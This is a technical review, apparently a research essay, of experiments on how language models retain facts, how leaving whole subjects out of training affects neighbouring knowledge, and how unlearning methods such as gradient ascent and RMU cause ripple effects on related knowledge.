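Training on the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the first fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1).

The same ten later facts followed each of the 24 first facts, so they can't have been chosen for their relation to any particular one. O'Neill and colleagues don't report whether some of them happened to share a subject. The result is therefore about how a model learns other content, whatever that content is. The experiment also didn't test removal, since the model learned all ten later facts in every condition. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the change could explain much of the difference.

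In a longer run with twenty facts, all taught as repeated statements, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about earlier facts, compared with 46% when the facts were taught through varied examples. But the later training had not erased the earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, and found that the log-probability it assigned to a statement of the fact had kept a median of 69% of the rise produced by training. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained content from a later fact. This resembles the hidden email addresses, in that the model gives a newer answer while an older one is still in its weights. General damage to the model probably contributed too, since even with varied examples, training on the twenty facts lowered its average score on unrelated tests from 81.0% to 62.3%.

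In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how different kinds of later training affect recall of memorized facts. They trained models, including Llama 3 8B, on 2,000 facts until recall was perfect, and then on a second dataset. For facts taken from trivia questions, average recall fell to 39.8% when the second dataset contained other facts, and to 57.9% when it contained chat, code or mathematics. But similarity between the datasets didn't reliably predict how far recall fell. It fell to 45.6% after training on more trivia questions from the same source, to 4.3% after training on another collection of facts, LAMA, and to 9.4% after training on one set of mathematics problems.

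Their explanation uses the gradients that also appear in influence scores. If A is the first dataset and B the second, one small training step on B changes the model's error on A by approximately

change in error on A ≈ −η ∇L(B)ᵀ ∇L(A)

where η is the size of the step and the two gradients are those for B and A. If the dot product is positive, a step that improves B also improves A. If it is negative, learning B makes the model worse at A, and if it is zero, A stays the same. Related texts could have gradients that agree or gradients that conflict. Two reports of the ferry fire that name the same port might support each other, while a report of a similar fire at another port might pull the prediction away.

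Other content can also help a model remember a text it shares nothing with. Chen and colleagues had models memorise random strings of characters, then trained them on facts, after which average recall of the strings fell to 13.5%. When they mixed random word sequences into the first stage and general text into the second, recall was 53.2%, although none of the added material overlapped with the strings. Someone who saw only that removing this material lowers recall by about 40 points might wrongly conclude that the model had stored the strings through their relations to it.

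### Capacity, dilution and overwriting

There are three common explanations for competition between training texts, and each has different consequences for a deletion experiment.

One reason that removing other content might help is that a model has limited capacity. In a 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can store 2 billion bits, or 0.02 bits per token of a 100-billion-token corpus. It can't store most of its training data, so deleting some texts might make room for others.

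But the capacity a text takes up depends on more than its length. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which one-eighth of the tokens came from a target set of biographies. When the rest consisted of biographies of a huge number of other people, the models stored up to 20 times less about the target people than when trained on the target biographies alone, even though they saw those biographies equally often. When the rest repeated the biographies of a small number of people, it had little effect on this. Deleting the same number of tokens at random, as a control, may therefore free more or less capacity than deleting the related text. For example, deleting related text that is mostly boilerplate frees very little.

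Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. It failed the test with random pictures, and eleven invented facts take up a negligible share of the capacity of a model with 4 billion weights.

Dilution means that the target accounts for a smaller share of all the training updates. Deleting other text raises that share. If the experimenter deletes 30% of the corpus and makes one pass through the rest, the model trains on the target as often as before, but on less of everything else. If the experimenter instead repeats the remaining text to keep the number of steps the same, the model sees the target about 1.4 times as often. The Hubble comparison is of the first kind, because both corpora gave the target the same number of updates. The larger corpus could therefore weaken the memory only through its additional updates on other text.

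Without a size-matched control, dilution can hide a model's dependence on related text. Suppose a model trained on a small shipping archive completes 40% of the passages in a report on a ferry fire. All other coverage of the fire, a fifth of the archive, is then deleted, and the retrained model still completes 40%. If deleting a random fifth instead raises the figure to 52%, then losing the coverage lowered recall by 12 points, and the benefit of a smaller archive offset that loss.

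Overwriting happens when later updates change the weights in ways that raise the error on the target, so it depends on the order of the training data as well as the amount. Deleting text that comes before the target in training won't prevent any overwriting, but deleting the same amount from the end of training might. A control should therefore remove text from the same parts of the training run as the targeted deletion. Shuffling the data achieves this on average, but a text with only one or two copies can end up near the beginning in one run and near the end in another, so several runs are necessary.

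This doesn't matter much when the deletion is tiny, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but it could matter a lot when someone leaves a whole subject out of the training data.

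## What happens to neighbouring knowledge when a whole subject is left out of training?

Developers sometimes leave a whole subject out of a model's training data to keep the model from learning it, for example because the knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. Leaving out a subject is also a very large data ablation. If memories depend on related text, a model trained without virology should be worse at other areas of biology, even though its training data still includes them.

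When a subject is left out of training, a model can do worse in a neighbouring field even if its memory of that field didn't depend on text about the subject. The filter may have mistakenly deleted documents about the neighbouring field itself (over-deletion), or the test of that field may include material that really belongs to the removed subject (test overlap). Suppose someone deletes everything about shipping and then tests the model on the history of port towns. The model may do worse because the filter deleted town histories that mention ships, or because the test asks when the ferry service opened.

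### Deleting whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. These subjects include virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

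To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects, which gave 6,178 terms. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strict version, they deleted all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the web documents used for most of the training and 9.36% of a more scientific mixture used at the end. In a gentler version, a second model checked the flagged documents from the final mixture and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% of that mixture was removed. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of the remaining text.

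| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, choosing from four options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

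Random guessing scores 25% on the first two tests. In the second, O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately by the probability the model gave it, so the model couldn't compare the options. Both filtered models scored close to chance on that test.

The MMLU scores suggest that the strict filter deleted too much. The two filtered models differ only in the final mixture, where the gentler filter put harmless documents back. This almost restored the MMLU score, while knowledge of the removed subject stayed low. If the model had lost points because it didn't know the removed subject, restoring harmless documents shouldn't have recovered them. The strict filter certainly deleted many such documents. In tests on labelled documents, only 44–58% of those it flagged were about the target subject, and its list included terms as general as "bioinformatics".

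I wouldn't put much weight on this difference, though, because it is under two points between individual training runs, and the LAMBADA scores of the same two models differ by seven points for no obvious reason. MMLU also covers law and history, so it is a weak measure of biology knowledge in particular. O'Brien and colleagues included a separate set of high-school and college biology questions among their general tests, and they describe the effect of filtering on general knowledge as minor.

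The filtered models still did well on questions about a paper on the removed subject when the prompt included its abstract. This was an easy test, since a non-expert could have answered the questions from the abstract, but it suggests that the models lacked facts rather than the ability to read biology.

### Deleting single tokens

Deleting whole documents almost unavoidably removes some text on other subjects, because an article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted only the medical tokens and tried to keep biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages.

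To identify the medical tokens, the researchers first looked for medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal vectors into features that respond to particular themes. They labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated these features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly, so that the label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then trained a smaller classifier on these examples and used it to label the whole training set.

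They then tried two kinds of deletion. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

After token filtering removed medical content from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They evidently couldn't work out medicine from the biology they still had, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and made no difference to scores on other sciences and non-scientific subjects.

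Rathi and Radford also ran a comparison that helps separate over-deletion from dependence. They trained models with 521 million weights after deleting between 3% and 50% of the tokens, either as whole documents or one token at a time. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained on token-filtered data was better at predicting biology. Since both had lost about the same amount of medical knowledge, dependence on medicine can't easily explain the difference. The likelier cause is that the document filter removed biology text along with the medicine.

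They also reduced test overlap by removing medical tokens from the biology articles used for testing. That leaves the slight drop on biology questions, which could mean that biology knowledge depends on medical text. But the classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and I expect many of these mistakes fall on the border between medicine and biology. At this scale, learning biology seems to depend very little on medical text.

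However, removing medicine and measuring biology may be an easier test than removing biology and measuring medicine. A textbook on cell division can leave out medicine, but one on infectious disease relies on a good deal of biology.

### Reserving weights for one subject

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. Besides filtering out the biology articles, they tried Selective Gradient Masking, which keeps those articles in the training data but confines what the model learns from them to a few weights that can be deleted later.

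In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block. Training then goes as follows:

1. When the model trains on a biology article, it uses all its weights to make predictions, and the training algorithm computes a gradient for every weight. Before the update, the algorithm sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
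2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the algorithm sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. The model learns to manage without them, and only the ordinary weights change.
3. The remaining nine-tenths of the other articles get normal training, which can change every weight.
4. At the end, the experimenters set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to update them most. This matters for the third step because Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, and an article labelled as medicine can contain plenty of biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved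 weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only about 1 million tokens of it.

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which reports a similar spread from labelled to unlabelled text. One experiment applied the gradient rules to only 20 tokens related to virology. After the reserved weights were removed and the model had some retraining on virology, prediction error rose by 0.182 on virology papers and by 0.032 on general web text. The rise was still larger on the papers when the 20 tokens were excluded from the calculation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. The removable part is then a set of whole subnetworks.

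### Biology, its neighbours and everything else

Shilov and colleagues compared the method with two document filters. The narrow filter deleted only biology articles, while the wide filter also deleted articles on the neighbouring fields of medicine, chemistry and earth science. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, with other text replacing the deleted articles.

To make the prediction errors easier to interpret, the researchers converted them into amounts of computation. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve

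ℓ = α C^(−β)

to each group of test articles, where ℓ is the prediction error, C is the computation used in training, and α and β are fitted constants. For any filtered model, the curve gives the computation C* at which an unfiltered model would make the same error. The compute penalty is then 1 − C*/C. If an unfiltered model could do equally well with 93% of the computation, the penalty is 7%, and a negative penalty means that the filtered model does better than the unfiltered one.

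| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

(On Rathi and Radford's scale, a 95% penalty would be a twentyfold slowdown.)

The narrow filter comes closest to the test we want, because it keeps the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science in the training data. The model's performance on those fields still got 7% worse. That figure may understate the effect, because performance on culture, geography and history improved by 10%. If biology were unrelated to medicine, performance on medicine should have improved as well, so the effect of the relation between the subjects could be nearer 17 points.

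These percentages are rough, though. Replacing 3.7% of the tokens gives every other subject only about 4% more training, which shouldn't be worth 10% of the computation. Either the conversion is off by several points or leaving out biology freed some of the model's capacity for other things.

Shilov and colleagues set their test articles aside before training, so the models had never seen them. The 7% therefore measures how much worse a model gets at predicting an unfamiliar article, such as one on pneumonia. It doesn't show whether the model would forget an article it had been trained on.

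Test overlap could also account for some of the loss, since these researchers, unlike Rathi and Radford, tested on whole articles. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used Selective Gradient Masking to make models with different degrees of entanglement. They also suspect that articles in the neighbouring fields contain unlabelled biology. Because each article had only one label, some articles that were partly about medicine will have counted as biology and been left out.

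The wide filter also deleted the neighbouring fields' own articles, which raised the penalty for those fields from 7% to 67%, but for biology only from 95% to 96%. Someone who believed the filter removed only biology could easily have mistaken this result for strong evidence that medical knowledge depends on biological knowledge.

Selective Gradient Masking had a penalty of 38% in the neighbouring fields, although the model had trained on all their articles and on the biology articles. The absence of biology can't explain most of this, because the narrow filter's penalty in those fields was only 7%. The method's general penalty can't explain most of it either, since it was 5% on culture, geography and history. The rest presumably comes from the third step, in which articles on medicine and chemistry could change the reserved weights. Deleting those weights also removed whatever the model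 had stored in them from these articles.

That is reasonable evidence for the weak form of the claim, since what the model learned about neighbouring fields used some of the same weights as biology. It's less clear how much of the lost material was medicine and how much was biology in medical articles. The method left less biology behind than either filter, so some of the lost material must have been biology. The experiment removed weights rather than text, so it can't show that the model needed the biology text to remember anything about medicine.

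### Learning the missing subject again

Another test of whether neighbouring knowledge helps is how fast a model later learns the missing subject. Shilov and colleagues trained their filtered models further on a mixture that was half biology, until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The model with the wide filter, which hadn't learned medicine, chemistry or earth science, needed 92 million biology tokens. The model with the narrow filter, which had learned them, needed 85 million, only about 8% fewer.

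I would have expected a bigger head start if new memories relied heavily on related ones. But the other half of the mixture came from the rest of Wikipedia, including the neighbouring fields, so the model with the wide filter could partly catch up during training.

Both figures are large compared with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data, so these models were learning most of the subject from scratch. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking also needed 92 million tokens. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject. An ordinary model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU caught up after 13 million tokens. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

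O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject. They report that these models resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back.

In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models falsified papers on the removed subject, hoping to make the true facts even harder to learn. Scores on the real questions often went up instead. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If related text can raise scores without teaching any of the facts, removing it could lower scores without any loss of facts. This would be a problem for any study that measures neighbouring knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

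### Testing verbatim recall in filtered models

None of these three studies reports a completion test. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used question answering. Rathi and Radford used prediction error, exam questions and written answers. Shilov and colleagues used only prediction error, because their models were too small for the relevant exams. Like the results from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, these results don't show whether a model can recite a text.

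Such a test might not need any new training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, and the strict filter kept more than 91% of the web documents, so the filtered and unfiltered models both trained on those. Someone could take passages on ordinary cell biology from these shared documents, give both models the openings, and count how many each one completes. Passages on unrelated subjects would serve as a control, to show how much the two models differ in recitation generally. The tester would have to leave out any documents that the filtered models saw a second time.

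If the filtered model fell behind only on cell biology, that would be evidence that the middle form of the claim holds for ordinary prose, at least for texts that share a subject. The tester would also need to check the deleted documents for near-copies of the passages, because shared wording could otherwise explain the difference.

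## When a model unlearns one topic, what else does it lose?

Retraining a model without a topic is far too expensive to do for every unlearning request. Unlearning methods instead change the weights of the already trained model. The user supplies a forget set, the data to remove, and usually a retain set, the data to preserve.

Unlearning methods nearly always affect more than the forget set. A ripple effect is an unintended change in knowledge near the target, as when a model unlearns anthrax and then gets questions about flu wrong. Ripple effects appear to be good evidence that a model stores knowledge through relations, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the methods change the weights.

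### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Each step changes the weights so that the forget set becomes less probable. On its own this soon damages the rest of the model, so people usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call the combination gradient difference and give its loss as

L_diff = −L(forget set, w) + L(retain set, w)

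where w stands for the weights and each L on the right is an average prediction error. One step goes like this:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of forget examples and computes the gradient of the model's error on them.
2. It does the same for a batch of retain examples.
3. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the first error and lowers the second.

The error on the forget set has no upper limit, so the experimenter has to decide when to stop the procedure.

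For a small step of size η, the error on some other text N changes by approximately

change in error on N ≈ η ∇L(F)ᵀ∇L(N) − η ∇L(R)ᵀ∇L(N)

where F is the forget batch and R the retain batch. The first term is the formula that Chen and colleagues used for forgetting during later training, with the sign flipped. If a training step on F would make N easier to predict, a step of unlearning F makes N harder to predict. The second term can cancel the damage, but only if the retain set contains text whose gradient resembles that of N.

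### Pushing activations in a random direction

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the vectors that a model computes in its layers as it reads. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which is also the source of the WMDP-Bio questions. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

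L = E‖h(x_F) − c u‖² + α E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

The method works as follows:

1. The experimenter keeps a frozen copy of the original model, draws one random direction u (a vector of length 1), and chooses a number c that sets how far to push.
2. The model reads a forget passage x_F. The first term is the squared distance between its activations h at one chosen layer and the point c u.
3. The model and the frozen copy both read a retain passage x_R. The second term measures how far the model's activations have moved from those of the copy, h₀, and α sets how much this counts.
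4. The algorithm changes the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce the total.

If this succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same vector for every token of a passage the model is meant to forget. Dang and colleagues show that the scores for the next token then scatter around values that don't depend on the passage. The model's predictions become less confident, and it produces wrong answers or nonsense.

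Unlearning will also alter the activations of a harmless virology passage if they resemble those of forget-set texts in the early layers, unless the retain term prevents it, because nothing in the finished model marks which texts belong to the forget set. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a forerunner of RMU that pushed activations towards a calculated "novice" direction rather than a random one. It lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing scores 25%. The average over 57 general subjects fell by only 1.5 points and college biology scores held up, but introductory virology scores fell greatly.

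The retain set in that experiment was general Wikipedia text, and the researchers acknowledge that the method couldn't determine from it exactly what to keep. They had also collected a retain set of harmless biology, but they didn't use it because unlearning worked better when the retain set had little in common with the text to be unlearned. Related text could teach the model the removed knowledge again. At least some of the damage to virology may therefore come from the choice of retain set.

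General scores can also miss damage that appears only with certain prompts. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports that a model can still answer clean questions after unlearning but become unstable when a harmless prompt mentions something close to the removed subject.

### Fictitious authors, real authors and world facts

In 2024, Maini and colleagues built an early test of what else a model loses when it unlearns something. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned two existing models on all 4,000 pairs, then made them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

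They measured recall with ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, training on the pairs raised the score from 0.36 to 0.98, so the model was reproducing its training answers almost word for word. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of verbatim recall than most work on unlearning is.

Maini and colleagues report that when Llama 2 unlearned ten fictitious authors through gradient difference, its recall of the other fictitious authors dropped sharply too. Recall of real authors fell less, and recall of general facts hardly changed. They take this as a sign of "knowledge entanglement". In some other runs, this pattern disappeared because the models produced gibberish about everything.

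The order matches how closely each group is related to the forgotten authors, but it also matches how well the model had probably learned each group. Llama 2 was trained on each fictitious answer five times, whereas facts about famous writers and world capitals presumably appear in a great many of the documents it first trained on. The retain set offered little protection. The method draws no more retain examples than forget examples, so five passes over the 200 questions to be forgotten used at most 1,000 examples from the 3,800 questions the model was supposed to keep, and most of those 3,800 were never used.

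The result for real authors is more useful for judging the claim about memory. Llama 2 had learned about them before it was trained on the fictitious ones, so its memory of them can't have depended on the forget set. Unlearning the forget set still weakened that memory.

### Damage at a thousand distances

Three groups of questions give only a rough idea of how damage falls off with distance. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define the ripple effect as a curve:

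R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over all topics c′ at distance x from the target

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the model after unlearning, and U is the share of questions about a topic that a model answers correctly.

To measure this curve, they had a language model name the main topic of each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, which gave 584 topics. For every topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning. The language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, producing 352,961 different questions. For influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other flu viruses. Those ranked between 50 and 100 include one on rhinoviruses, and those beyond 500 include one on a cyberattack on the British Library.

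Rinberg and colleagues gave the questions to eight versions of Llama 3 8B, each made to unlearn the target topic with a different method. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target, but the pattern varied by method. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering, caused large losses at every distance. Two other methods kept accuracy close to normal on distant topics.

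The long-range losses are probably exaggerated. An article can be close to one of the 584 topics and far from another, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. Each question therefore appears at nearly eight distances on average. The methods removed the whole subject at once, so a question counted as far from anthrax may be about smallpox, which they also removed.

Another weakness is that the right answer is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because both models get the same questions, but unlearning might change which letter a model picks when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A damaged model that always picked C would score 44%, and one that always picked A would score 10%. Such letter preferences could account for some of the difference between methods near the target, although they wouldn't explain why the damage shrinks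 with distance from it.

Accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. Their wording suggests that the models trained on the test questions while unlearning, but the designers of RMU say they didn't use those questions. Their forget set for biology consisted of papers that the question writers had drawn on. The new questions ask for facts from an encyclopaedia, and a model could lose the specialist detail in those papers while keeping such facts. That would produce the same gap even if phrasing played no special role.

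Rinberg and colleagues tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as well as Llama to find out whether the curves depend on the model. They found nearly identical curves for all four models and concluded that the curve is a property of the method. However, the four models are not fully independent, because Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral. There is less evidence for RMU, which they describe running on only Llama and Zephyr, although the caption of the RMU plot mentions four model families. They tried the other six methods on Llama alone.

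### Measuring entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of internal representations or weights between two bodies of knowledge. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score for it based on the vectors that a model computes for each example:

ES = (V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

μ_R and μ_F are the average vectors of the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the average over both. V_R is the average squared distance of the retain vectors from μ_R, and V_F is the same for the forget set. The score is high when the two sets are spread out and their centres lie close together.

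If the vectors lie on a line, with two retain examples at 0 and 2 and two forget examples at 4 and 6, the centres are 1 and 5 and the overall average is 3. Each set has a spread of 1, so the score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. Moving the forget examples to 2 and 4 shifts their centre to 3 and raises the score to 2.

Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning in image classifiers, using forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium or high scores. Every method they tried did worse when the score was high. Performance fell most for methods that attach wrong labels to the forgotten pictures, probably because training the model to mislabel one picture also pushes it towards giving very similar pictures the same wrong label. But the sets contained different pictures, so something other than the score might have made some sets harder to remove.

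### Same data, same methods, six models

Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same data and varying the model. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. To reduce entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a few reserved weights. They applied it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. They never deleted the reserved weights, so all six models still had their knowledge of biology when unlearning began.

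They first checked that the models differed. For each pair of subject areas, they took 1,024 test passages and averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each passage. They then compared the two sets of vectors using Zhao and colleagues' score, the sliced Wasserstein distance, and maximum mean discrepancy. The sliced Wasserstein distance reflects how far the vectors in one set would have to move to match the other set. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the means of the two sets after mapping the vectors into a richer space.

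On all three measures, biology moved further from everything else as the share of masked steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models split into three that are more entangled and three that are less. The neighbouring fields (medicine, chemistry and earth science) also moved away from the remaining articles, although masking treated both alike. They moved only a quarter to a third as far as biology did.

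Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with several settings each and five runs per setting:

- Weighted gradient ascent is gradient difference with more weight on tokens that the model already predicts confidently.
- RMU pushes the activations on biology text towards random directions, as described above.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Its loss is L(retain set, w) − λ√(average of (wᵢ − wᵢ₀)²), where wᵢ₀ is the starting value of weight wᵢ and λ sets how much distance counts.

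The third loss contains no forget set. The method relies on the model losing whatever the retain set doesn't rehearse.

Methods differ in how much they remove, so the researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, when the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third. They define the retain cost as the accompanying rise in error on articles outside biology and its neighbouring fields.

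| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, compared with the least entangled | Cost in the neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order among the models |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |

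One exception is the model with 20% masked steps. All three measures place it in the more entangled group, but under RMU its retain cost was about as low as the less entangled group's. Wybitul and colleagues don't explain this, but RMU's retain costs were about a hundredth of those of weight divergence regularisation, so a small disturbance could change the order. They give a similar reason for the lack of order in the neighbouring fields, where they think the differences were too small to detect.

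They also warn that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because they changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models. Location, meaning which weights hold the knowledge, is an obvious candidate. Wybitul and colleagues treat location and entanglement as separate properties, but Selective Gradient Masking could change both. If biology occupies fewer weights in the less entangled models, unlearning might do less damage for that reason. The three measures compare only final-layer vectors, so they can't separate the two explanations.

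Even so, this is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes some of the damage, because neither the data nor the methods can explain the differences among the six models. It supports the weak form of the claim, that memories share weights, and suggests that the amount of sharing depends on how the model is trained.

### Is the curve a property of the method or the model?

Rinberg and colleagues attribute the ripple curve to the method, while Wybitul and colleagues show that the model matters. Both could be right if ordinary training leaves most models about equally entangled. The four models in RippleBench all have 7 to 34 billion weights, were trained mainly on English text, and went through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). No one has reported training them to keep biology separate, so they would all correspond to the 0% model in Wybitul and colleagues'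 experiment.

Small differences in entanglement may also have little effect. Under weighted gradient ascent, the models with 0%, 20% and 40% masked steps had similar results, and the large improvement came only at 60%. Four ordinary models could differ in entanglement as much as those three and still produce curves that look alike.

The two sets of results overlap less than the conclusions suggest. RMU is the only method that both teams tried on more than one model. RippleBench measures knowledge near the target, where Wybitul and colleagues found no clear order for RMU. Their clearest result came from weighted gradient ascent. The most similar method in RippleBench is gradient difference, which Rinberg and colleagues tried only on Llama. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarser measure than prediction error, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still rank it first.

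Anyone with access to the models could check whether similar entanglement explains the similar curves by computing the entanglement score for biology in each of the four base models and running gradient difference on all of them. Similar scores and similar curves would fit the explanation. If the scores differed widely but the curves still matched, entanglement of this kind would seem to matter less in large models than in small ones.

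The choice of subject probably matters too. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes studying this by changing only the forgotten subject while keeping the model and algorithm fixed. A single entanglement score is unlikely to predict the outcome for every method, because *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that the correlation between a fact's connections and what survives unlearning is positive for one method and negative for another.

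### Damage from the edit and dependence on missing data

A ripple curve compares a model before and after an edit, whereas the middle form of the claim is about retraining without the related text. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80% of questions about the history of port towns, but only 62% after it unlearns a ferry company. A model trained from scratch without documents about the company answers 77% correctly. The missing text therefore accounts for only 3 of the 18 percentage points lost, and the edit caused the other 15.

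The formulas show why the edit can do so much more. The influence scores that Yu and colleagues used estimate the effect of retraining without F. They multiply the same two gradients as the formula for gradient ascent, but with the correction H⁻¹ between them. This shrinks the effect in directions where even a small change in the weights would worsen many of the model's other predictions. In retraining, the remaining data keep the weights from moving far in those directions. Gradient ascent has no such correction, so the gradient and the number of steps determine how far the weights move, except where the retain set happens to contain examples that hold them back.

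Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked this out exactly for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They removed one example f by gradient ascent and compared the result with a model retrained without f. On average, the extra squared error on a retained example q is

(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²

plus a term that becomes negligible as the number of examples grows. Here x_q and x_f are the feature vectors of the two examples, σ² is the noise in the data, and c depends on f and on the size and number of steps. If the vectors have length 1, a neighbour with a dot product of 0.9 suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a dot product of 0.3. Leaving one example out of a large training set barely changes a retrained model, so the edit causes nearly all of this damage. A curve that shrinks with distance can therefore appear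 even when no example depends on the deleted one.

Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. After the networks unlearned the digit 9, the digits whose internal vectors were most similar to those of 9 lost the most accuracy compared with a retrained network. They also analysed another method, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set. Their analysis suggests that enough training on retained examples can make the model behave like a retrained one on those examples, but not necessarily on new examples close to the deleted ones.

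Their experiments used only linear models and image classifiers. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where retained examples with internal vectors close to those of the forget set lose the most. But it measures the loss against the original model, so its results don't separate damage caused by the edit from the effect of not having trained on the forgotten data.

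RippleBench contains evidence that much of the damage comes from the edits. All eight methods aimed to remove the same subject from the same model. If the curve showed how much neighbouring knowledge depended on that subject, the methods should have produced roughly the same curve once they had removed it, but they didn't. The curves also changed during unlearning, which the model's dependence on its training data can't explain, because that was fixed before unlearning began. Accuracy under RMU kept falling from one saved version of the model to the next, while under ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

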